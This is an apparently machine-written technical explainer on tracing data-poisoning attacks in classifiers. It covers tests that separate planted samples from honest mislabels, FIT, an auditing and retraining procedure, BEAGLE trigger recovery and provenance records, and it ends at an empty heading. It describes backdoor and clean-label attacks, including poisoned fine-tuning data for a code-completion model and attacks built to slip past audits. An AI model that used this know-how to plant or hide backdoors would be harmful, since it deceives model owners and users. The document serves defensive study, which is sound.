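Poison Forensics starts from an error that somebody suspects an attacker caused. Most of a classifier's errors have other causes, and the right repair depends on the cause. In a user study, *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024), people proposed fixes ranging from correcting labels to collecting new data, and their choice depended heavily on what they thought had caused the model's error.

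### Five possible causes

Suppose F labels a photograph of a truck "deer". An attacker may have caused this by planting samples in U, but there are at least four other explanations.

Some training samples may have wrong labels by accident. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) lists human error, faulty annotation tools and corrupted data as sources of wrong labels, and notes that the mistakes can be random or depend on the sample's content. Mistakes that depend on content are more likely to resemble an attack. If a labelling tool marks every truck photographed in snow as "deer", F can learn that rule much as it would learn a trigger.

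In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input after training has finished, so the training data may be sound. The attacker chooses the changes to push the input across F's boundary between two labels, and they are often too small for a person to notice.

F may also simply have failed to generalise, because it learned a pattern that works for most trucks but not for this one.

Finally, the kind of input may have changed since training, which researchers call distribution shift. *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix* (2024) describes a narrower case, covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. A model trained on daytime photographs faces covariate shift when it starts receiving nighttime ones. Software can produce a similar effect, so *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) separates changes in the population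 from changes in the pipeline that prepares the model's inputs. If an update swaps the red and blue values in every picture, the owner needs to fix the update instead of paying for new training data.

These causes lead to different expectations about what an investigator will find:

| Cause | Trusted baseline B | New models trained like F | Removing a small suspect group from U |
|---|---|---|---|
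| Planted samples in U | Usually right | Usually repeat the error | Ends the error |
| Honest labelling mistakes in U | Usually right | Usually repeat the error | Ends the error |
| Evasion attack | Often right, but the alteration may fool B too | Often avoid the error | Has little effect |
| Ordinary failure to generalise | Right or wrong, partly by chance | Differ from run to run | Usually has little effect |
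| Change in the kind of input | Usually wrong too | Usually make errors on such inputs | Has little effect |

These are only tendencies, and a single error can be an exception to any of them. The last column also needs a control, because removing samples leaves less data to train on. *TraceGuard* compares models trained after the removal of different sets of samples, and shows that the effect on the attack came from the choice of samples, not from the smaller training set. An investigator can make a similar comparison by removing a random group of the same size.

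The table has no column for whether somebody altered the input, because the answer doesn't settle whether the error was planted. Backdoor triggers and evasion attacks both involve an altered input. An unaltered input doesn't rule out planting, because attacks on a single chosen picture leave the input alone, and so do some backdoors. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes backdoors that respond to features an input may already have, such as an unusual car colour or a certain combination of words. If the input does contain a suspicious mark, copying it onto other pictures can help distinguish a backdoor trigger from an evasion attack. A trigger should give many of them the same wrong label, while a change calculated for one picture usually won't.

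An attempt to evade one classifier can also poison another, though whoever made it may only have wanted to get past the first. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) simulates this by taking harmful programs that were altered to evade detection and fooled one classifier, adding them to another classifier's training set, and varying the share τ that are falsely labelled "harmless". At τ = 0, every label is correct and the programs teach the new classifier to recognise evasion, while at τ = 1, every label is false and the same programs poison it.

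### Honest mistakes that look planted

The first two rows of the table are identical, so neither a baseline nor retraining can separate planted samples from a consistent set of honest mistakes. *X-WAD* (2026), a study of software that detects attacks on websites, gives a realistic example. The detector was missing many attacks, probably because similar attacks in its training data were labelled "benign". Someone poisoning the data would want the same result. About 13.8% of the dataset was mislabelled, which *X-WAD* treats as a data-quality problem to correct before the next round of training.

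Inspecting the most influential training samples is sometimes enough to reveal wrong labels. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) flipped labels in the training data and then examined individual errors. For one misclassified handwritten digit, all ten of the training samples that contributed most to the error had flipped labels. For a misclassified scan from another dataset, only three of the top ten had flipped labels, and some of the others had odd patterns or artefacts. An investigator who assumed that the most influential samples were all mislabeled would have misread the second case.

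Knowing which labels are wrong doesn't explain why they are wrong. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) show in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the structure of the data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature. Their detection method assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. That may be reasonable for a bright yellow square, but a labelling tool that fails on every snowy picture could also create a very strong feature. Evidence of intent therefore usually has to come from outside the training data.

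### Testing whether an error came from poison

Shan and colleagues proposed in 2022 that the first round of their search could also serve as a test for poisoning. Unlearning each of the first two clusters in turn gives two adjusted models, F₁⁻ and F₂⁻. The test treats the error as not caused by poison if

ℓ(F₁⁻(x), ŷ) > ℓ(F(x), ŷ) and ℓ(F₂⁻(x), ŷ) > ℓ(F(x), ŷ)

In words, the wrong label ŷ becomes less likely whichever cluster the model unlearns. Otherwise, the search continues as usual.

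The test rests on three premises:

1. Evasion attacks and ordinary errors depend on the exact position of the borders between labels. Every large part of the training data helps to set those borders, so unlearning either cluster should disturb the error.
2. An error caused by planted samples doesn't depend on most of the ordinary data, so unlearning ordinary samples should leave it in place or strengthen it.
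3. The first split puts the planted samples largely on one side. If it divided them between the clusters, unlearning either one could weaken the attack, and the test would wrongly clear it.

The first premise is less obvious than it sounds. Suppose F calls a cat "dog". Unlearning a cluster of ships and trucks will probably shift the border between cats and dogs a little, but that could make "dog" either more or less likely. The formula counts only a rise in the loss. If unlearning each cluster were equally likely to raise or lower the loss, independently of the other cluster, both losses would rise for only a quarter of ordinary errors, and the other three quarters would be false alarms.

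The test did much better than that in trials, correctly classifying all 2,500 errors as not caused by poison. Shan and colleagues used four evasion attacks. Two of them (PGD and CW) use the model's weights to calculate the alteration, and the other two (Boundary and HSJA) query the model repeatedly. On each of their five datasets, the researchers tested 100 altered inputs per attack and 100 ordinary errors. Unlearning a large cluster may generally make a model less certain about inputs near a border, which would explain why the losses rose so reliably.

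Even with no false alarms among 500 ordinary errors, the test's true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.6% at the usual 95% confidence level. That is low for someone investigating one suspicious error. But planted errors are so rare that if an owner tested every error, even a 0.6% rate could produce more false alarms than real detections.

These trials measured only false alarms, but the main tracing experiments suggest that the test also rarely misses a real attack. Recall averaged over 1,000 attack inputs was at least 96.8% for every combination of attack and dataset. If those averages counted a missed attack as zero recall, the test missed at most about 3% of the attack inputs.

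The most important gap in the trials is honest mislabelling. They also left out changes in the kind of input, and Shan and colleagues say that a full study of errors without poison was beyond the scope of their paper. With the trucks in snow, unlearning a cluster of frogs and birds would probably leave the error in place, so the test would report poison and the search would then find the mislabelled trucks. The search would correctly identify the samples responsible, but they would be honest mistakes rather than poison. A positive result therefore shows at most that a group of training samples caused the error. An attacker might also produce a positive result by staging an error to incriminate an innocent supplier.

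### Comparing the error with a random input

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* presents a later test based on a different premise. It reuses the two FLForensics scores and calculates them for each participant in a joint training project. The score s is for the misclassified input, and s′ is for a random input. The two scores should be similar for an ordinary error, while an attacker's participants should have a high s and a low s′.

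The method first groups participants with similar scores and keeps the groups whose average s is positive. It decides that the input was not an attacker's target if every one of these groups satisfies

0.2 ≤ Σs′ / Σs ≤ 5

It was right about 48 of 50 target inputs and 49 of 50 other errors. These are good results, but the sample is small, and one false alarm in 50 is too many for routine use on every error.

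The method fails when an attacker has tried to make the model bad at everything, because no particular input is the target and the misclassified input and the random one give similar scores. Honest mistakes could also make a participant look like an attacker. For example, a participant whose labelling tool fails on trucks in snow would have a high s for a snowy truck and perhaps a low s′ for random pixels.

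### Finding attacked inputs before anyone reports an error

The tests above need a known error. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* presents FIT, a "framework for identifying targets" that can search a collection of inputs without being told which of them F got wrong. Hammoudeh and Lowd reason that an attacker who can add only a limited number of samples must make them unusually influential on the target. An ordinary input has many weakly influential training samples and very few strongly influential ones, while an attacked input has an unusually large group of strongly influential ones.

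FIT first calculates the GAS score vᵢ of every training sample i for a given input, using the label F gave that input. It then converts each score into an anomaly score:

σᵢ = (vᵢ − median(v)) / Q(v)

Q measures how spread out the scores are. To calculate it, FIT takes the differences between all pairs of scores, sorts them, finds the value about a quarter of the way up the list, and multiplies it by 2.22. For scores that follow a normal curve, this gives roughly the standard deviation. FIT doesn't use the ordinary standard deviation because even a few planted samples, with their extreme scores, could inflate it, which would make those samples look less unusual. The median and Q stay usable until about half of the scores are corrupted.

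FIT then looks at the κth largest anomaly score, where κ is a number the user sets, and ranks the inputs by it. The setting matters because an ordinary input can have one or two very influential training samples, such as near-copies of itself. Here is an invented example:

| Input | Largest anomaly scores | Value used if κ = 1 | Value used if κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.0, 2.9, 2.7 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
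| Attacked | 5.1, 4.9, 4.8 | 5.1 | 4.8 |

The ordinary input ranks first when κ = 1, and the attacked input ranks first when κ = 3. But κ also sets the size of the smallest group that FIT can easily detect. If the attacker had planted only two samples, the third largest score would belong to an ordinary sample and the attack would probably go unnoticed.

When there are several classes, detection usually improves if FIT calculates the median and Q only from training samples that carry the input's predicted label, and compares the input only with other inputs that received the same prediction. Scoring every training sample for every input is slow, so for large models FIT can roughly rank the samples using one checkpoint and run the full calculation on the top 10%.

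Hammoudeh and Lowd tested FIT on the same four attacks they used for GAS:

| Attack | Attacked inputs | Other inputs | κ | Detection with FIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise burst in speech | 10 | 220 | 10 | Nearly perfect |
| Pixel change or faint noise in pictures | 35 | 250 | 10 | Nearly perfect |
| Altered sentences | 1 | 125 | 10 | Nearly perfect |
| Clean-label attack on one picture | 1 | 450 | 2 | AUPRC above 0.8 |

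The last row has only one attacked picture to find, so the AUPRC for a trial is 1 divided by that picture's rank, which gives 1 for first place and 0.5 for second. An average above 0.8 means that the attacked picture ranked first among the 451 candidates in more than 60% of the trials. The researchers compared FIT with four simpler rankings, based on the model's certainty or on distances between feature vectors. One of these came close to FIT on the picture backdoor, but none did well on all four attacks.

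The choice of κ is a possible weakness, because the researchers set it lower for the hardest attack and a real owner wouldn't know which attack to expect. But for the altered sentences, varying κ from 1 to 25 changed the AUPRC by at most 2.1%.

According to the paper, FIT may also fail if the planted samples influence the target no more than ordinary ones do, or if they make up so much of the data, perhaps 10%, that they no longer count as outliers. Poison Forensics did very well with 10% poison in its tests on balanced data, so owners may want to use both methods.

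FIT produces a ranking, but the owner still has to decide how far down the list to look. In the picture test, about one input in eight was an attack target, far more than most owners would face. The ranking also doesn't measure intent. Fifty pictures of snowy trucks mislabeled by accident could have the same effect on a new picture of a snowy truck as fifty planted ones.

### When planted and mislabelled samples are both involved

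The hardest cases involve both planted errors and other errors. Gu and colleagues used CalTrain to investigate one such case, in which a face recogniser labelled a picture of Eleanor Tomlinson containing the trigger as A.J. Buckley. The picture's nearest neighbours in the training data included both planted pictures and three mislabelled women.

In the Buckley class, only 49.7% of the listed images were correct, and about a third of the images the researchers could still open showed somebody else. They attributed the error to the planted and mislabelled images together.

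That conclusion could mean three things. The planted pictures might have been enough to cause the error, with the mislabelled pictures of women only making the model slightly more confident. The error might have needed both groups. Or the mislabelled pictures might have had no effect, and appeared on the list only because they resembled Tomlinson more than pictures of Buckley did. The list of nearest neighbours could look the same in all three cases.

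If the planted pictures were enough to produce the error, it makes sense to call them the cause. If the error needed both groups, each is a cause in the sense that removing it would have prevented the error, and asking which was the real cause would be a mistake.

An investigator could learn part of the answer without any retraining. The attackers made their model by retraining an existing face recogniser, whose training data included the mislabelled women but not the planted pictures. If that earlier model doesn't call Tomlinson "Buckley" when the trigger is present, the mislabelled women weren't enough by themselves to cause the error. The investigator could also check whether the poisoned model makes the same error when the trigger is removed from the photograph.

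Neither check shows whether the planted pictures alone could have caused the error on Tomlinson's picture. The model also classified a picture of Ridley Scott with the trigger as "Buckley", and all nine of that picture's nearest neighbours were planted. The trigger evidently can work without mislabelled pictures of women nearby, so the planted pictures were probably enough to cause the Tomlinson error too. An investigator could test this by checking whether the trigger works more often on women than on men, and then retraining the model without the mislabelled pictures of women.

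Whether the attack depended on the mislabelled pictures of women matters more for blame than for repair. The owner should remove both groups of pictures either way, because a class in which a third of the usable pictures show the wrong person will cause other errors. But if the attack worked only because of the mislabelled pictures, whoever assembled the original dataset also contributed to the error, though they meant no harm.

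## How an auditing module works, from unexpected output to repair

An auditing module combines the comparison with a trusted baseline, the search for responsible samples and the tests for different causes. Engineers run it after an unexpected output, giving it the error event, the deployed model F with its training recipe, the trusted baseline B, and both parts of the training data, T and U. It returns the likely cause, a list of suspicious samples from U, and the results of tests of whether those samples caused the error. If the tests succeed, it also returns a repaired model to the owner.

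*Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes Telltale, a filter that works earlier. It is meant for companies that collect data from many contributors and sell it to model builders. Telltale records how the loss on each sample changes during training, breaks that record down into frequencies, and flags the samples that don't fit the main cluster. In the paper's tests, it caught at least 95.5% of planted samples and flagged at most 0.61% of harmless ones. If an attacker had planted 300 of 50,000 samples, Telltale would flag about 287 planted samples and 303 harmless ones at those worst-case rates. A company could accept losing 303 harmless samples, but it couldn't use the list of flagged samples to accuse anyone.

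A detector such as PRISM, which Xu and colleagues built, checks each live input and can block an attack as it arrives. But it leaves the planted samples in U, so the next model trained on U will probably have the same backdoor.

*LoRA as Oracle* (2026) covers an auditor who has no access to the training data, only the finished model and a small set of clean samples. The auditor tries to find the label an attacker chose and remove the backdoor from the weights. This may repair the model, but it can't identify any training samples.

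### Published systems that come close

Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, distinguish audits before deployment from audits that start when somebody notices undesirable behaviour. They argue that checks before deployment aren't enough, because people often recognise a prediction as unwanted only long afterwards. Their system, Arc, adds an auditing phase to training and use so that several parties can audit a model without revealing their data to each other. It doesn't include a trusted baseline.

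CodeTracer, the system in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, investigates models that complete computer code. When a user reports an unsafe completion, the company that runs the model starts searching the data it used for fine-tuning (extra training of an existing model). A separate language model first writes a structured description of the unsafe code. CodeTracer then retrieves the most similar training files, and the language model judges whether each one contains the same unsafe logic. In the main experiments, most attacks planted only 20 files among 80,000 clean ones.

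The researchers assume that nobody tampered with the model before fine-tuning, so they could have used it as a trusted baseline, but CodeTracer doesn't compare the fine-tuned model with the original. Its search would also be hard to adapt to a classifier, because a wrong label is a single word, whereas an unsafe completion contains code that an investigator can look for in the training files.

There seems to be no published system called an auditing module that combines a trusted baseline with a search of untrusted data. The procedure below uses parts that different groups tested separately, so nobody has measured how well they work together.

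### The procedure

1. **Preserve the event, the model and the data.** Save the exact input, F's label and its scores for all the other labels, and keep unchangeable copies of F, T and U.
2. **Consult the baseline.** Give the same input to B and compare its label and scores with F's.
3. **Classify the cause.** Use new models trained like F, and the tests for poison, to decide whether U is a plausible cause. If it isn't, stop here.
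4. **Rank or cluster the samples in U** by how far the error depends on them.
5. **Remove the suspects** from a copy of the training set.
6. **Retrain** on what is left, with F's recipe and several new seeds.
7. **Replay the event** by giving its input to the new models.
8. **Compare with random removal.** Remove the same number of unsuspected samples instead, retrain, and replay the event again.
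9. **Have a person inspect the result** before anyone deletes the suspects for good or contacts a supplier.

Step 2 uses scores because labels alone can mislead. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* gives the example of a CLIP model with a backdoor for the label "banana". The researchers reconstructed a possible trigger from the model and added it to pictures. The backdoored model labelled the pictures "television", but so did the clean CLIP, so this answer came from an existing bias. The scores for "banana" had shifted most between the two models.

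In step 7, testing overall accuracy can't replace testing the event itself. *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (2025) describes an audit for joint training that retrains the model without each party's data in turn and blames a party if the model does much better without its data. According to the survey, this audit can't detect a backdoor because a backdoor hardly affects overall performance.

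The control in step 8 can also expose a poor ranking. In tests by Hammoudeh and Lowd on unattacked data, removing the samples ranked highest by influence functions, TracIn or GAS changed the chosen prediction more than random removal did. Removing the samples ranked highest by representer points changed it less than random removal did.

The inspection in step 9 can reveal an innocent explanation. In one case from *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a model labelled a sheep as a dog. One of the two most influential training pictures showed a dalmatian, and the other showed a dog and a sheep together. In both pictures, the method marked the parts showing dogs as the ones that had mattered. An inspector would probably attribute this error to ambiguous training data.

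Inspectors can't clear a sample just because it looks normal, since clean-label attacks use normal-looking pictures. Inspectors who expect to find poison may also see it in any odd picture. Mixing the suspect samples with random ones, without telling inspectors which are which, would help prevent this.

### What to store and what each step costs

Much of an audit depends on records that the owner made before the error. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends keeping cryptographically signed records of each checkpoint, the sources of the training data, the training settings and the evaluation results. A signature lets an investigator check that nobody has changed a record since it was signed.

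When several parties hold the data, even an honest auditor would reach the wrong conclusion if one of them handed over a cleaned-up copy. Arc, a system from Lycklama and colleagues, addresses this with short cryptographic receipts. During training, it creates a receipt that ties the model to its training data, and later extends the receipt to cover a client's input and the model's answer. The client can use the receipt to request an audit and to check that everyone has supplied the original data and model. A receipt can't restore lost data, so an owner who is allowed to keep a full copy should do so.

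The owner needs a complete record of how the classifier was trained. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) traces some errors in influence scores to calculations that assume the wrong optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), batches, data order or step-size schedule. The owner should therefore store all four from the real training run, along with the seeds and software versions.

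Some methods for finding wrong labels also track each sample's loss throughout training. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) points out that a model received from someone else doesn't come with this history. Recording it takes little storage for a small dataset. For 50,000 samples and 200 passes through the data, the history is 10 million numbers, or about 40 megabytes.

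The table assumes a classifier the size of those used on CIFAR-10, and five new models for each version of the training data.

| Step | What the owner must have stored | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve | The input exactly as F received it | Storage |
| 2. Consult B | B | One calculation per input |
| 3. Classify the cause | Training recipe | Ten training runs, which also serve later audits |
| 4. Rank or cluster | F alone, checkpoints or the full training run, depending on the method | From minutes to several training runs |
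| 5. Remove | An identifier for every sample | Almost nothing |
| 6. Retrain | Training recipe | Five training runs |
| 7. Replay | The saved input | Seconds |
| 8. Random removal | Training recipe | Five training runs |
| 9. Inspect | Samples in their original form | About an hour for 320 pictures |

Retraining takes most of the time. In Dey and Islam's experiments, one run on CIFAR-10 typically took 56 minutes, so 20 runs would take nearly 19 hours on one processor. With the faster setup that Ilyas and Engstrom used, 20 runs would take one to two hours. An owner whose model takes a week to train can't retrain it 20 times, but could use unlearning to narrow the list and then retrain once or twice. This would give weaker evidence that the result wasn't due to chance.

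### A worked example

In an invented example, an owner trains a classifier F on 40,000 trusted samples and a set U of 10,000 untrusted samples. An attacker has planted 300 pictures in U, all labelled "deer", and F then classifies a photograph of a truck as "deer". The audit flags 320 samples from U, and 288 of them are planted. Its precision is 288 / 320 = 90% and its recall is 288 / 300 = 96%. The other 32 flagged samples are harmless, and 12 planted ones stay in the training set.

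The engineers carry out the retraining steps. They choose the random samples from the unsuspected pictures labelled "deer", so that both deletions change the mix of labels in the same way. They also train five models on T and the suspects alone.

| Training data | Samples | Models that call the truck "deer" |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 50,000 | 5 of 5 |
| Everything except the 320 suspects | 49,680 | 0 of 5 |
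| Everything except 320 random "deer" samples | 49,680 | 5 of 5 |
| T and the 320 suspects | 40,320 | 5 of 5 |

The first three rows are strong evidence that the suspects, as a group, caused the error. If it made no difference which samples the engineers removed, all 15 models would have the same probability p of answering "deer". The chance of this exact result would then be p¹⁰(1 − p)⁵, which is highest when p is two thirds, at about 1 in 14,000. We can suppose that the models trained on T alone in step 3 all got the truck right. Comparing them with the last row indicates that the suspects caused the error even without the rest of U.

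But retraining without the whole group can't distinguish the 32 harmless pictures from the ones that caused the error. Suppose the inspector notices that 32 of the suspected pictures lack a yellow square that the others have. The engineers can put those 32 back and retrain. If the error doesn't return, they have no reason to think those pictures caused it.

The test doesn't show that the 12 missed samples are harmless either. They were too few to make F's successors mislabel this truck, but Shan and colleagues traced attacks that each targeted a single CIFAR-10 picture and needed only five planted samples. The missed samples might also add to a later batch from the same attacker. In a real audit, the investigator wouldn't know that there were 12, because calculating precision and recall requires knowing which samples the attacker planted.

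Finally, like any retraining test, this one can't distinguish planted pictures from honest labelling mistakes.

Suppose instead that the error had persisted after the engineers removed the suspects. Since models trained on T alone classify the truck correctly, something else in U must be contributing to the error. The engineers could keep the suspects out and search the remaining 9,680 samples.

### Repairing until the error disappears

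The procedure above removes one list of suspects and tests the result. In 2022, *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* proposed a repair that chooses the length of the list automatically. Hammoudeh and Lowd call it target-driven mitigation. It starts from the mislabelled input and repeats these steps for as long as the model gives the wrong label:

1. Calculate the GAS score of every training sample for this input.
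2. Convert the scores into anomaly scores, as FIT does.
3. Remove every sample whose anomaly score is at or above a cutoff ζ.
4. Retrain from the original starting weights.
5. If necessary, lower ζ so that the next round removes more.

Someone who filters out suspicious data without a known error has to guess when to stop, and may leave the attack working or discard a lot of good data. An auditing module starts from a known error, so it can stop removing data once the retrained classifier no longer makes that error. Starting with a high cutoff and lowering it slowly discards less good data but takes more training runs.

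The repair always succeeds on the input it started from, because it continues until that input's error is fixed. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe this success as guaranteed "tautologically". The repair would work just as well on an error that poison didn't cause. In the extreme case, the loop could delete every picture labelled "deer", and the new model would have no basis for labelling anything a deer.

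The informative results are therefore how much the repair deleted and what happened elsewhere. The figures below are for GAS.

| Attack | Planted samples removed | Harmless samples removed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise burst in speech | 98.4% | 0.07% | 0.0 |
| Pixel change or faint noise in pictures | 87.6% | 0.50% | −0.1 |
| Altered sentences | 99.6% | 0.02% | +0.2 |
| Clean-label attack on one picture | 65.1% | 0.02% | 0.0 |

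Removing even a small percentage of the harmless data can matter to an investigator. In the second row, the training set had 9,850 harmless pictures and 150 planted ones. The repair removed about 49 of the harmless pictures and 131 of the planted ones, so more than a quarter of the deleted pictures were harmless.

The two backdoor attacks also allow a repair to be tested beyond the input it was based on, because the same trigger works on many inputs. After a repair based on one speech recording, the attack success rate across all the attacked recordings fell from 100% to 4.7%. For the picture backdoors, it fell from 90.5% to 11.9%. Both are large improvements, but the repair did not fully remove the picture backdoors.

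In the last row of the table, the loop stopped with about a third of the planted pictures still in the training set, because removing the others had already ended the error. That may be enough for an owner who only wants the error fixed, but an investigator would have an incomplete list of the planted pictures.

Chance can also end the loop too early, because each round trains only one model. The single-picture attack succeeded in 77.9% of trials on average. If an attack on a given picture works in 78% of training runs, about one in five retrained models will classify that picture correctly even if no training data has been removed. Training several models before stopping would be safer.

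An attacker who knows about the repair could plant samples that make it delete far too much training data. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest limiting deletions and having a person take over when the limit is exceeded. They also mention that someone who understands the attacked input could use a much simpler repair, which is to add a rule that corrects the answer for that input and leave the training data alone.

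### Why detection scores are a poor guide to repair

Choosing the search with the best detection score would avoid retraining. Dey and Islam tested this shortcut in October 2026, using the FLIP attack on CIFAR-10's labels, and judged each method by the model that retraining produced.

Two of the methods, Confident Learning and a prototype audit, appeared in the earlier comparison of AUROC and AUPRC. Confident Learning is a standard way of finding wrong labels. The prototype audit averages the DINOv2 feature vectors of each class, drops the 20% of pictures farthest from the average, and averages again. It treats a picture as suspicious if the picture lies closer to another class's average than to its own. Confident Learning had a slightly higher AUROC on dogs relabelled "cat", but it left attack success 2.6 times as high as the prototype audit did.

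AUPRC isn't a safe substitute for retraining either. On two attacks, a finer version of the neighbour test had a higher AUROC and AUPRC than the original, but the attacks still succeeded slightly more often after retraining (11.4% against 8.6%, and 56.9% against 53.6%). The prototype audit's results varied by about 2.5 points from seed to seed, so this reversal may be partly chance, unlike the 2.6-fold difference.

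They also compared the prototype audit with SPECTRE, the defence that FLIP's inventors recommend. SPECTRE looks for unusual patterns in the features of a model trained on the false labels.

| Attack | Defence | Pictures deleted | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks as "deer" | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Trucks as "deer" | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Trucks as "deer" | Prototype audit | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
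| Dogs as "cat" | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dogs as "cat" | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dogs as "cat" | Prototype audit | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

SPECTRE deleted 20% of every class, while the prototype audit deleted about 6% of the data and did better on both measures. To catch 90% of the false "deer" labels, SPECTRE had to delete 8,555 correctly labelled pictures, while the prototype audit had to delete only 69.

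This comparison puts SPECTRE at a greater disadvantage than a real audit would. SPECTRE had to search every class because a defender who screens data doesn't know which label the attacker chose, whereas someone investigating an error event does. When the researchers told SPECTRE the attacker's label, it found 83% of the relabelled dogs, along with 1,739 correctly labelled pictures. This is roughly comparable with the prototype audit, which found 90% of the dogs along with 2,082 correctly labelled pictures. SPECTRE also needs a model trained on the suspect data, which doubles the work of screening, but an investigator already has such a model, F.

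Dey and Islam then let the attacker choose labels that would get past the prototype audit. Two defenders each deleted 5% of the data and retrained. The one using the prototype audit caught 28.4% of the false labels, and attack success was 24.2%. The one using the neighbour test caught 45.0%, but attack success was still 22.2%. Three seeds are too few to establish a difference that small. Either deletion lowered attack success by only four or five percentage points compared with no defence.

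One possible reason is that the remaining false labels were still enough for the model to learn the rule. Attack success can't fall to zero for this pair anyway, since even a cleanly trained network confuses some dogs with cats. The evidence for a general limit is thin, because it comes from one dataset and one type of attack. Still, an owner who catches more planted samples shouldn't assume the model has become safer.

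The same experiments show that an audit that scores well against one attacker may do poorly against another. With a fixed limit on false alarms, the prototype audit found only 1.4% of the relabelled dogs when the attack was designed to evade it. The simple neighbour test, which had scored worse before, found 58.5% of them.

If deletion stops helping, an owner can correct the suspicious labels or give those samples less weight in training, although Dey and Islam tested neither. The owner can also change F directly. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) describes methods that adjust a model's weights or structure, often with a small set of trusted data. It also distinguishes a repaired model's overall accuracy from how well the repair preserved the model's normal performance. A repair can fix some ordinary errors and introduce as many new ones, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. The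 owner should therefore count negative flips, this time with F as the old model and the repaired model as the new one.

### Recovering the trigger

An audit can also return the trigger itself. *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) splits an attack input into a clean picture and the trigger added to it. The investigator needs F, about ten attack inputs with their true labels, the attacker's label, about 100 clean pictures, and an image generator trained on ordinary pictures.

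For a trigger such as a sticker, BEAGLE assumes that each pixel of the attack input is a mixture:

x′ = (1 − m)x + mt

Here x is the original pixel, t is the trigger's pixel, and m is between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the trigger shows. With x = 0.2, t = 1 and m = 0.5, the mixed pixel x′ is 0.6. Anyone who knows t and m can reverse the calculation:

x = (x′ − mt) / (1 − m) = (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.2

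At first the investigator knows neither t nor m. BEAGLE starts with a rough guess at the trigger, subtracts it, and uses the image generator to turn the result into a realistic picture. It then subtracts that picture from the attack input to get a better guess at the trigger, and repeats the process. BEAGLE also needs the generator where a sticker hides the picture completely, because m is 1 there, so the original pixel is lost and the formula would divide by zero.

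Two checks guide the search. F must give the attacker's label to clean pictures after the recovered trigger is added to them, and it must label the recovered clean pictures correctly. For triggers that change the whole picture, such as a colour filter, BEAGLE replaces the mixture with a formula that calculates each new pixel from the old pixel and its eight neighbours.

The triggers BEAGLE recovered had an attack success rate of 96%, compared with 45% for those from Februus, an earlier method that cuts out the suspicious area and fills the gap. The models correctly classified all of the clean pictures BEAGLE recovered and 38% of those from Februus.

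Owners can also use the results to check other models for the same type of attack. BEAGLE summarises the range of sizes, positions and colours it has found, then searches a new model for any effective trigger within that range. Scanners built this way were right between 88% and 98% of the time. Adding a recovered trigger to another model's inputs doesn't work well, because attackers vary the trigger's shape, colour and position. In tests on 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each of five attacks, that approach was right between 55% and 83% of the time.

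An auditing module could use BEAGLE's output to search the training data, though BEAGLE doesn't do this itself. If the trigger is a yellow square, the investigator can look for yellow squares in U. This wouldn't work for FLIP, whose trigger never appears in the training set.

A recovered trigger would also allow a better test of a repair. Instead of relying on the one input that started the audit, the engineers could add the trigger to 1,000 ordinary pictures and measure how often the repaired model gives the attacker's label. An attack on a single unmodified picture has no trigger to recover, so the engineers can only run that picture through several retrained models.

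## From suspicious samples to the people who supplied them

When an audit ends with 320 suspicious samples, the owner will want to know who is to blame. Blaming a supplier requires three separate claims, each supported by different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| These samples caused the error | Retraining without them, with random removal as a control |
| This supplier delivered them | A record made on arrival that nobody can have changed since |
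| This supplier meant harm | Evidence from outside the training data, such as messages, payments or account logs |

A supplier may deliver harmful samples without knowing it, so the harm alone does not show that the supplier intended it. Samples from a supplier who does mean harm may also have no effect.

Including harmless samples on the list matters more when the list is used to accuse someone than when it is used to repair the classifier, because each sample points to a person or a company. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) warn in *UTrace* that a false accusation can have legal consequences for an innocent data owner. Recall still matters because several parties may have planted samples together, as Shan and colleagues point out, and a search that misses one party's samples may never identify that party.

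### Recording where a sample came from

CalTrain, the joint training system that Gu and colleagues built in 2018, keeps a provenance record with four fields for every training sample:

- **Fingerprint:** the sample's feature vector, taken from the trained model.
- **Label:** the class the sample had in training.
- **Source:** the participant who supplied it.
- **Hash:** a short string calculated from the sample's exact data.

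After the classifier makes an error, the investigator uses the labels and fingerprints to find the closest training samples, and the source field shows whom to ask for the originals. The investigator doesn't have the originals because participants submit encrypted data, which CalTrain decrypts only inside protected hardware.

The hash lets the investigator check the file a participant hands over. Changing a single pixel changes the hash completely, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same hash. If the hashes match, the disclosed file is the one used in training. If they don't, the participant may have swapped the picture for a harmless one or just saved it again in another format, so suppliers need to keep exact copies. Gu and colleagues assume that participants will cooperate, and the hash is no help if a participant has deleted the file or refuses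 to disclose it.

The source field depends on a different check. Each participant encrypts its samples with its own secret key and attaches a tag, which CalTrain verifies with the same key. CalTrain discards any sample that fails, so an outsider can't add samples or alter them on the way.

A valid tag shows that somebody used the participant's key, but not who used it. CalTrain also holds a copy of the key, so the tag convinces only people who trust CalTrain's hardware. A digital signature that only the participant could produce would be better evidence in a dispute.

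### Counting suspects by supplier

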